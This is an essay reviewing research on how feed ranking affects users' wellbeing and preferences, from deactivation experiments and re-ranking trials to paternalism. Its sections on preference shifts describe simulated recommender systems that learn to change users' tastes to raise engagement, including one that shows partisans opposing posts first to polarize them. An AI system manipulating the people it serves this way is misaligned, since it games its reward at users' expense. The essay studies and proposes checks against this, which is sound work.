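*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five. Afterward, people said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off the platform improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

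The gain from leaving Facebook is enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is 22% of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, compared with 15% for leaving Instagram. The Instagram result is less secure because it is no longer significant after correction for the study's many other outcomes. The researchers also found a gain of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but they had not planned that comparison in advance.

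Reviews of smaller experiments have produced different results. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles and found that using social media less improved wellbeing by 0.17 SD. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 review of 35 studies, found improvements of 0.36 SD in wellbeing and 0.22 SD in symptoms of depression. But a third review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), looked only at people who abstained, and PsyPost reports that it found no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction.

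The 35 studies had 7,160 participants in total, less than a quarter of the number who finished the 2020 election experiments. Small experiments produce more extreme results by chance, and journals tend to prefer striking results. So for adults who take a few weeks off, the true effect is probably closer to 0.04 to 0.06 SD than to 0.36.

### Why leaving is a poor guide to re-ranking

Reordering a feed might improve wellbeing by more than the 0.06 SD gained from removing it entirely.

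Changing a feed's ranking could affect wellbeing more than leaving the feed does, because leaving removes the feed's good and bad effects together, while a ranker can change them separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that envy of other people's holidays lowers users' wellbeing by 0.12 SD, quarrels lower it by 0.04 SD, and news of friends raises it by 0.10 SD. People who leave lose all three and gain 0.06 SD. A ranking that removed only the holiday posts would raise wellbeing by 0.12 SD, twice as much as leaving. One that removed only the news of friends would lower it by 0.10 SD.

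People who deactivated Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, deactivating Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9. Deactivating Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and essentially all of that time went to other apps. These experiments therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing.

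Felton (2026) points out another limit: a person in such a trial quits while their friends carry on. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if everyone quit. The students who would pay for a campus-wide break from TikTok seem to have understood that quitting together is different from quitting alone. Experiments on ranking have a similar problem. If a new ranking shows one user kinder posts, their friends still see the old feed and write posts suited to it.

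### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The best way to learn what re-ranking does is to re-rank people's feeds and survey them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on three platforms at once in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025, around the presidential election.

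Participants installed an extension in their desktop browser. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, it collected the top posts, typically about 50, and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned a new version of the feed. The control group's posts made the same trip and came back unchanged, so any delay was the same for everyone. Each person had the same ranker on all three platforms:

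- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations.
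- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the topics in the person's feed.

The researchers had announced in advance that their main test would pool all five. This table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations (SD), compared with the platforms' own rankings. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

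| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | 0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | 0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 |
| All five | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.003 |

Polarization here means how much more people like their own party than the other one. On a 100-point scale, this gap shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. American polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this drop would undo about two and a half years of that growth. A ten-day experiment on X moved people's feelings about the other party by about two points (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024), so an effect of this size is at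 least believable.

Under the rankers, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32, or about 11%. The rankers therefore did not simply drive people away. Nobody knows why time on X rose, but Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute.

The user experience index measures whether, in the last two weeks, people had a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw something they considered bad for the world. User experience got worse, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for less polarization. The team planned to examine ten outcomes, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below 0.005. The reported standard errors imply p-values of about 0.002 for experience and about 0.02 for polarization, so only the experience result would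 pass.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, offers two possible explanations. The team couldn't test the rankers on users and improve them first, and news about the other party may just be "kind of a downer". Stray and colleagues add that some rankers replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from strangers. That fits the results for Challenging Stereotypes, but Diverse Approval also replaced posts and barely changed people's ratings. Add News removed nothing and had the worst ratings.

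### What the null result rules out

Wellbeing, measured with the WHO-5, changed by an estimated −0.003 SD (standard error 0.019), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03. If these rankers had raised or lowered their users' average wellbeing by 0.05 SD, as large an effect as leaving Facebook or Instagram has, the study would probably have detected it.

The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. With this standard error, it would have had only a 56% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.04 SD. For any single ranker, the standard error is about 0.028, so gains or losses of 0.05 SD remain possible.

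The rankers also affected little of what people saw. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where it recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of their scrolling was probably on phones, where the experiment didn't change their feeds.

"Six months" is also an overstatement. Three of the rankers started on X and Reddit in early October but on Facebook only on 21 October. The researchers ran their second survey from 29 October and their last in mid-January. Some people therefore answered about a week after their Facebook feed changed, and nobody using those three rankers had a changed Facebook feed for more than about 13 weeks before the last survey.

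Above all, nobody designed these rankers to improve wellbeing. Four were meant to reduce polarization and the fifth to inform people. The experiment is decent evidence that a platform can pursue those goals without harming its users' mood much. It provides almost no evidence about rankers designed to reduce envy or help people get to bed on time.

The team had also hoped to detect short-lived effects. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, published before the experiment, describes a plan to ask brief questions inside the feed alongside the long surveys. One asked whether reading the platform that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. It received only 2,297 answers, which showed no significant change.

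### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) removed insults from feeds and found that wellbeing fell, even though this seems like the safest way to improve it.

Their browser extension covered the same three platforms. For some participants, it hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. For some of these participants, it also hid posts that treated a group as inferior. For others, it hid either nothing or a similar amount of content at random. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD worse among people with the toxicity filter than among the rest. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Random hiding had no effect, so the cause was apparently the loss of toxic posts rather than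 the loss of content in general.

The researchers think that people lost contact with their social world. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among those with the filter. The harm was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from peers, and almost absent for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers discuss particular topics. People can learn how a cousin is doing even from the cousin's rude posts. Some evidence also supports a less flattering explanation, that people think better of themselves when they can watch others behave badly.

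This result is uncertain. The analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. In a study of that size, only estimated effects of about 0.1 SD or more are statistically significant, so significant results tend to be overestimates. It would be surprising if filtering insults on a desktop computer did two and a half times as much harm as staying on Facebook. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that moved toxic posts down had no detectable effect on wellbeing, although that team used a different scale and left the posts in the feed.

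Even if the true figure is much smaller, it's a good reason not to assume that a nicer feed makes people feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

### Enjoyment on Bluesky

In May 2026, *Nature* published an experiment in which researchers controlled the entire feed. They could do this because Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed for its users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*, William Brady's team recruited 2,000 American users and gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts for engagement, one showed them in reverse-chronological order, and the third, "diversified extremity",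 gave less weight to accounts that post most often and most extremely.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, users of the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

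The two official accounts differ on how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says it did not moderate content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the feed, because limiting how often one account appears is far easier to defend than having a classifier judge what people write.

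Neither account reports a change in mood, life satisfaction or mental health, and people can enjoy a platform without it improving their wellbeing. The difference in enjoyment also appeared only after the election, on a platform whose users lean left. But the result weakens the claim that people would be bored without the outrage. It also contrasts with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where user experience fell. One possible reason is that Brady's team compared its feed with an engagement ranking it had built itself, while the Challenge compared its rankings with those that Facebook, Reddit and X had spent years refining.

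### Facebook's attempt in 2018

Facebook once changed its ranking with wellbeing as its stated reason. In December 2017, two of its researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, published a summary of the evidence. They wrote that people tended to feel worse after passively reading Facebook, while exchanging messages and comments with others, especially close friends, was associated with feeling better. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

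A ranking system can't measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook assigned points to each type of interaction, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in September 2021. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook also adjusted the points for how close the two people were.

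Suppose a friend's baby photo gets 40 likes and two long comments, for 100 points. A post about immigration gets 5 likes and ten long, furious comments, for 305. Without the adjustment for closeness, the immigration post counts as about three times as meaningful as the photo.

According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers later warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative to be seen. One party's team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. The documents also suggested that managers' worry about falling engagement was a second motive for the change.

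The company replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the change for polarization in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the points rewarded argument.

It is plausible that talking with close friends is good for people, but much of the research was correlational, and happier people may simply comment more. Facebook then used comments and reshares as a proxy for talking with close friends. These are easier to count, but they can also come from arguments between strangers. The score meant to reflect wellbeing therefore still measured engagement, with different weights.

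### Testing a ranker for wellbeing

Given all this, it makes more sense to use wellbeing to check a ranker than to score posts. A platform would rank posts for something it can predict, such as what users say they want on reflection, and periodically test whether the resulting feed is making their lives worse. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose the scale in advance, and include at least one measure of mood, one of mental health and one of the goods that a feed might crowd out, such as sleep or time with friends.
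2. Decide how much harm is too much. The team might refuse to launch a ranker unless the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 0.05 SD.
3. Survey people, assign them at random to the old or new ranking on all their devices, and survey them again after three and six months. Include those who have stopped using the platform.
4. Get at least 9,800 answers per group. The confidence interval is then about 0.03 SD either side of the estimate, so a harmless ranker would usually pass. Any group that might be especially at risk, such as young women on Instagram, needs a sample of its own.
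5. Publish the result, whatever it is.

There are reasonable objections to doing even this. Effects are so small that most tests will find nothing, and a company could then advertise a feed as "tested for wellbeing" even though the test could not have detected a loss of 0.02 SD. If it tests 20 rankers that make no difference, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement by luck. Randomly assigning individuals doesn't show what happens when everyone's feed changes and creators adapt. The platform would also be collecting answers about depression from hundreds of thousands of people, who may not want it to have them. Some people object to a company trying to improve its users' wellbeing at all.

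A critic could add that asking people about their experiences on the platform is cheaper than measuring their wellbeing. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants' answers about their experiences showed a clear effect, while the same participants' wellbeing scores showed no clear effect. For routine changes to a ranking, asking about experiences is probably the better choice.

In the toxicity experiment, people whose toxic posts were hidden were no more likely than the control group to report that their experience of social media had changed, even though their symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse. If that finding holds up, some harms will show only when someone asks about them directly. A platform with a billion users can ask 20,000 of them how they are when it makes a change as large as a new ranking target.

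## Checking whether the feed has changed what its users want

After six months on a new ranking, users may want a larger share of the posts in their feeds than they did at the start. The ranking may have become better at finding what they wanted, or they may have come to want what it shows them. The second is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the feed helped to cause. A shift isn't necessarily bad, but satisfaction surveys can't distinguish it from an improvement in the ranking.

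### How a feed can meet its target by changing the user

A feed that ranks for preferences does well when its posts match what the user wants, and it can improve the match by changing either the posts or what the user wants. This is true whether the platform measures preferences by clicks or by survey answers. It is also true of considered preferences, because waiting a day before answering removes temptation but doesn't undo the effects of a year of using the feed. Even life satisfaction can rise because the user has come to expect less.

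If a team tries 20 rankings and keeps the one with the best survey answers after six months, it will tend to favour rankings that move people towards easily satisfied tastes, even if nobody at the platform intends this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user rates a feed from 0 to 1 in each of 20 rounds. They give a steady feed 0.6 every time. A shifting feed shows them things they rate 0.3 for five rounds. Then their tastes change, and they rate the same sort of thing 0.9 for the other 15. The totals depend on which preferences count:

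| Preferences used for the rating | Steady feed | Shifting feed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | 12 | 15 |
| The user's original preferences | 12 | 6 |
| The preferences the user ends up with under each feed | 12 | 18 |

The shifting feed scores higher than the steady feed by the first and third standards and lower by the second. The third comparison is also odd because a different person rates each feed, one whose tastes stayed the same for the steady feed and one whose tastes changed for the shifting feed.

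The result also depends on the length of the test. By moment-to-moment ratings, the shifting feed is behind until round 10, when both feeds have 6 points, and ahead from then on, so it would win only a test that ran longer than 10 rounds. Long tests are usually better at detecting lasting value, but they also leave more time for a change in the user to raise the feed's score.

### Predicting a shift before launch

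Ideally, a platform would know whether a new ranking will change what users want before launching it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such shifts from records of what users saw and chose.

The researchers use lists of numbers to describe the items and what each user values, as in Agarwal and colleagues' model of return visits. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict their next choice. The researchers train the network to make these predictions match people's real choices. To forecast the effect of a new feed, they simulate a user's visits. The feed shows the simulated user some items, the network predicts which one they would choose, and that choice is added to their history before the next round. Simulating many users this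 way shows how their tastes would probably change.

The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the paper assumes that people are much more likely to choose items they value more. If users have trouble with self-control on a feed, a model like this could count their lapses as preferences.

The forecast also needs a baseline, since tastes change for many reasons. The paper uses both the user's initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed from a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. A large departure from either is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

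The researchers then train a feed to avoid such departures. They score it on the sum of three totals, which rate the chosen items by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their random-feed preferences. If the user in the 20-round example would have kept their original tastes under a random feed, the steady feed now scores higher, with 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 against the shifting feed's 15 + 6 + 6 = 27.

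These are the paper's main results, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Feed | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed without the penalty gained the most engagement by shifting users' tastes into one small region. Judged by their initial preferences, what users ended up choosing was worth nothing to them. The feed that planned only one step ahead also shifted tastes, though less, so short-sighted ranking doesn't fully protect users. The penalty prevented most of the shift, but value measured by users' current preferences was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term feed. The paper describes that 30% loss as slight, though few platforms would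 agree.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but not that real feeds behave this way. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made simulated users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that the feed would score higher with them than with other users. The feed with the penalty was also bound to score well on the totals it was trained to increase.

A real platform would have only the learned model of its users, and that model made some large errors. It ranked the feeds correctly but overrated an unpenalised feed that the researchers had trained on simulated users. It estimated that feed's score under random-feed preferences at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. A platform relying on this estimate would have concluded that users with undisturbed tastes would mildly approve of the feed.

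### A recommender that learns to polarize

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* compares the preferences users end up with. Another approach is to ask whether a system recommends things because of how they will change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

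In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Under the simulation's rules, seeing posts from the other side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a 75% chance.

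The system learned to use this rule. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them posts from the other side, which they rarely clicked. Then it switched to posts from their own side and got the extra clicks. It didn't do this to centrists, whose preferences it had no useful way to change.

A much cruder recommender, which picked its first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned about as many clicks. So tampering brought little benefit, but the system learned it every time the researchers retrained it. This is worrying because a small gain may be enough to produce the behaviour, though it is also somewhat reassuring that a platform might be able to prevent tampering without losing much engagement.

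Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing rule into their simulation, basing it loosely on studies of social media users, so the simulation can't show that people react this way. It does show that a system rewarded for long-run engagement can find and use such a reaction if it exists. The risk is greatest for systems that plan sequences of posts. A feed that only adds up predicted responses to each post can't choose an unpopular post now to get more clicks later, though it can still change people by accident.

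### Eight standards and how they fail

To penalise bad shifts, a platform needs a standard for which ones are bad. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight such standards and found a serious problem with each.

Two of the paper's examples explain most of the problems. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates each one −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates later ones +100. Derek, an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If an assistant pushes him into becoming one, he will hate it.

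| Standard for rating what the system does | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Converting Bob pays off by the third round |
| The user's final preferences | Bob's original objection counts for nothing |
| The user's initial preferences | Locks in views the user might outgrow, and keeps Derek miserable as a poet |
| The preferences the user would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and Derek may still become a poet |
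| The user's preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The user's preferences about the next step only | Favours clickbait, because users lose trust only later |
| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes |

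The penalty in the 2022 paper adds up the first, third and fourth rows. This reduces the damage when one of them is wrong, but someone still has to choose the weights.

The last row allows some influence. A system passes if every version of the user it could bring about would rate the system at least as highly as having none. A good tutor might pass, since a student can be glad of the lessons both before and after learning algebra. The paper's goal is a passing system that can't be made better for one version of the user without being made worse for another.

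How strict this test is depends on what the feed is compared with. In the 20-round example, suppose that having no feed is worth 0. The shifting feed then easily passes against no feed, because the original user gives it 6 and the later user gives it 18. It fails against the steady feed, because the original user gives the steady feed 12. A platform could therefore truthfully say that its feed is better for its users than no feed, however their preferences change, even if many of them would have preferred a different feed.

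Carroll and colleagues conclude that every standard they tried either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assumed that the system knew people's preferences and how those preferences change, so more data wouldn't solve the problem. But their examples show only that each standard can fail, not how often it would. They also point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without settling these questions.

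### What experiments have found in people

The simulations assume that a feed can change what people want. Experiments have tested three things that are easier to measure: the ratings people give, their political opinions and the accounts they follow.

Seeing a system's rating can easily change the rating people give. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people a system's rating for a television programme and had them rate the programme immediately after watching. People's ratings moved towards the one they had seen, and moved further when the researchers shifted it further. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't simply repeating a number. In later experiments, described in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned song recommendations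 also changed how much people would pay for the songs.

This doesn't mean anyone's taste in television changed. Someone unsure whether a programme deserved three stars or four may have taken the displayed rating as a hint and forgotten it by the next day. But the effect can mislead a platform. If it displays a prediction, collects a rating that the prediction has influenced, and trains on the result, its predictions will look more accurate than they are. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays caused less bias than numerical ones, though none removed it entirely. It is simpler not to show people a predicted rating before asking for theirs.

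Political opinions seem much harder to change in one sitting. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose further videos from four recommendations at a time. For some people, three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while for others only two did. In the fourth experiment, people watched a set sequence of videos that either became more extreme or didn't.

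The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. This is good evidence that half an hour of slanted recommendations does not radicalize most people, but weak evidence about the effects of a year of them, or about a small group who are unusually easy to influence, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also warns that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

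A longer experiment on a real platform did find a change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 24% who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithmic one shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching had no significant effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

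Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back, which suggests that its influence is not easy to reverse. Among the 76% of participants who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological one moved by 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a full reversal.

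The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and turning it off doesn't undo those follows. In a chronological feed afterward, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for them than for people who had never switched.

The experiment didn't test whether the effects persist when people go back to a chronological feed, as Nature Asia's summary suggested they do, because no group was assigned to turn the algorithm on and then off again. The results for turning it on and turning it off come from different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out other differences,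 such as a stronger wish for control. A direct test would turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and survey them after each change.

These results are also about opinions, and someone can change their mind about Ukraine without wanting different posts. The new follows are closer to a change in what people want, because following an account is a request to see more of it. But some people may have found accounts they would have liked all along.

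### Sour grapes and acquired tastes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by unknowingly adjusting their wants to what they can get. On a feed, a user who rarely sees friends' posts may stop caring about them. The user will then report being content in a survey, and a platform that ranks by survey answers will show even fewer posts from friends.

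But people also change their tastes for good reasons. Someone who learns the rules of cricket may start to enjoy it, and many people dislike coffee or free jazz at first. If the shifting feed in the 20-round example shows jazz, the user puts up with five dull rounds and gains a lasting pleasure. If it shows conspiracy theories, the ratings can be exactly the same, so no formula that uses only the ratings can tell the two cases apart. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example of Bob, which can describe welcome influence if the story is changed and the mathematics is kept.

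Elster suggested checking whether a changed preference reverses when people's options change. A fox that gave up on grapes only because they were out of reach should want them again once it can reach them. But someone who has learned something doesn't unlearn it when their options change. A platform could test this by showing people plenty of their friends' posts again for a few weeks. If they soon want more of them, their earlier indifference was probably an adaptation to seeing so few.

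The test is less useful in the other direction, because a lasting change may come from learning, propaganda or habit formation. In the X experiment, the old options never fully came back, because people's feeds still included the accounts they had started following. So the lack of a reversal there doesn't show that people had learned something.

It helps to ask how the change came about. Did the person see a fair range of alternatives? Do they know the feed was pushing them in one direction, and would they still approve of the change if they did? Can they explain what they now see in the subject that they missed before, as a cricket fan usually can? These questions are hard to automate, but a researcher can put them to a few dozen users whose tastes have changed a lot.

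### Checks a platform can run

A platform can keep a random held-out group of users on an older ranking for six months or a year while everyone else gets the new one. At the end, it shows both groups the same posts and asks which they want more of. If each group rated its own feed instead, the platform couldn't tell whether the answers differed because of the posts or because users' preferences had changed. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a reliable difference in their answers is a preference shift caused by the difference in ranking.

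Detecting a shift of 0.12 SD would take about 1,100 answers per group, by the same formula as for wellbeing. The comparison shows the effect of one feed relative to another, because the older ranking isn't neutral. New users are especially valuable because the feed hasn't influenced them yet. For the same reason, a chronological baseline should use the accounts people followed at the start.

The platform could then swap the rankings for some people in each group and survey them again a month later. This would test whether any change reverses in the same people, which the X experiment did not test.

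**A platform can compare users' ratings from before and after a ranking change.** Suppose it is about to launch a ranking that some volunteers have already used for six months. In January, before the launch, it asks other users to rate a mixture of posts from their own feeds and from the feeds of volunteers with similar tastes, without showing which posts came from which. In July, after six months on the new ranking, the same users rate the mixture again. News will be stale by then, so the platform should use posts that don't date, or replace old ones with similar new ones.

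| January preference | July preference | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New feed | New feed | The new feed suits them better |
| Old feed | New feed | Their tastes have moved, for better or worse |
| Old feed | Old feed | The new feed is worse for them |
| New feed | Old feed | They tired of it, or miss something they had before |

Only the second row involves a conflict in which the platform benefits from the change. Neither the January answer nor the July answer should automatically take priority, because the user had little experience of the new feed in January and had been influenced by it for six months by July. The platform should at least count the users in this row and find out what they have come to want. If most of them have moved towards the same few topics, and those topics earn the most watch time, it has good reason to suspect that the ranking changed what they want.

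**Platforms can ask users to consent to the direction of change.** People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to enjoy long articles more than they do, or to care less about celebrity gossip. Carroll and colleagues call these meta-preferences and note that their own model can't represent them directly. A platform can ask, for example, "Would you like your feed to help you get into longer articles, even if you don't enjoy them at first?" If the user agrees, low ratings at the start don't mean the feed has failed, and a later change in taste is what the user asked for.

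Users have to be asked whether they want a change before it happens, and the question has to describe the change. A user who accepts terms of service that mention "personalisation" hasn't agreed to become more interested in politics. Approval afterward is much weaker evidence than agreement beforehand, because someone the feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist will happily approve of the change. Regret is stronger evidence than later approval, because the user objects despite the feed's influence on them. It therefore makes sense to ask both before and after, and to give later objections more weight than later approval.

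A platform can't ask users in advance about changes it doesn't foresee, and most changes will probably be unforeseen. For example, it may learn only from the held-out group that its ranking makes people want more political posts. It can then tell users what it found, ask whether they want to continue, and offer them a way back. Restoring the old ranking may not be enough. On X, the accounts people had newly followed would still have shaped what they saw, so users also need an easy way to review the accounts they have followed since the change.

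## Whether ranking for a user's own good is paternalistic

A platform that ranks for reflective preferences or wellbeing will sometimes hold back posts that its users would have clicked. If it does this because it thinks users are better off without those posts, some will object that their own good is none of the platform's business. Philosophers and economists have long debated the same objection to seat belt laws and to employers enrolling workers in pension plans, and most of their arguments also apply to feeds.

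### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", he wrote (quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012).

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a modern definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another if three things are true:

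1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The only reason for the act is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

A platform that demotes threats to protect the people threatened isn't being paternalistic towards its readers, by the third condition. Whether re-ranking meets the first condition is less clear. Users can still search for a demoted post, so re-ranking hardly affects their liberty. But *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with someone's decision-making, and changing what a person sees first can do that.

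A paternalistic act may still be justified. A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose only when those means are likely to defeat their ends, while a strong paternalist will also override the ends. A weak paternalist can require a helmet for a motorcyclist who cares more about safety than comfort, but only a strong paternalist can require one for a motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in their hair. On a feed, showing less gossip to someone who has said they want less of it is at most weak paternalism. Hiding war news to help someone sleep better, when they follow the war out of duty, is strong paternalism. Ranking for reflective preferences therefore steers people towards their own ends, while ranking for measured wellbeing can replace those ends with the platform's.

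Dworkin also distinguishes soft paternalism from hard, using Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist may stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him cross if he does. A feed that pauses after an hour to ask whether the user wants to continue is softly paternalistic, as long as users who say yes can continue.

In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that interference usually does more harm than good, which creates only a presumption against it. The second is that free choice has value in itself. Better data about users could answer the first argument but not the second. Mill reversed the presumption for children, so these arguments mainly concern adults.

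### Some order must be chosen

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think that anyone who arranges other people's options inevitably influences their choices. Their example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. What customers choose depends on how the director arranges the food, so she cannot base the arrangement on what they would have chosen on their own. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that her only sensible aim is to make her customers better off. They call such an arrangement a nudge if it predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing people's incentives.

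Their argument is even stronger for feeds, because a feed has to show posts in some order. Newest-first order, for example, favours the accounts that post most often. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) applied similar reasoning to recommender systems early on. It argued that these systems already affect people's moral development by influencing their choices, so designers should deliberately steer people towards good lives.

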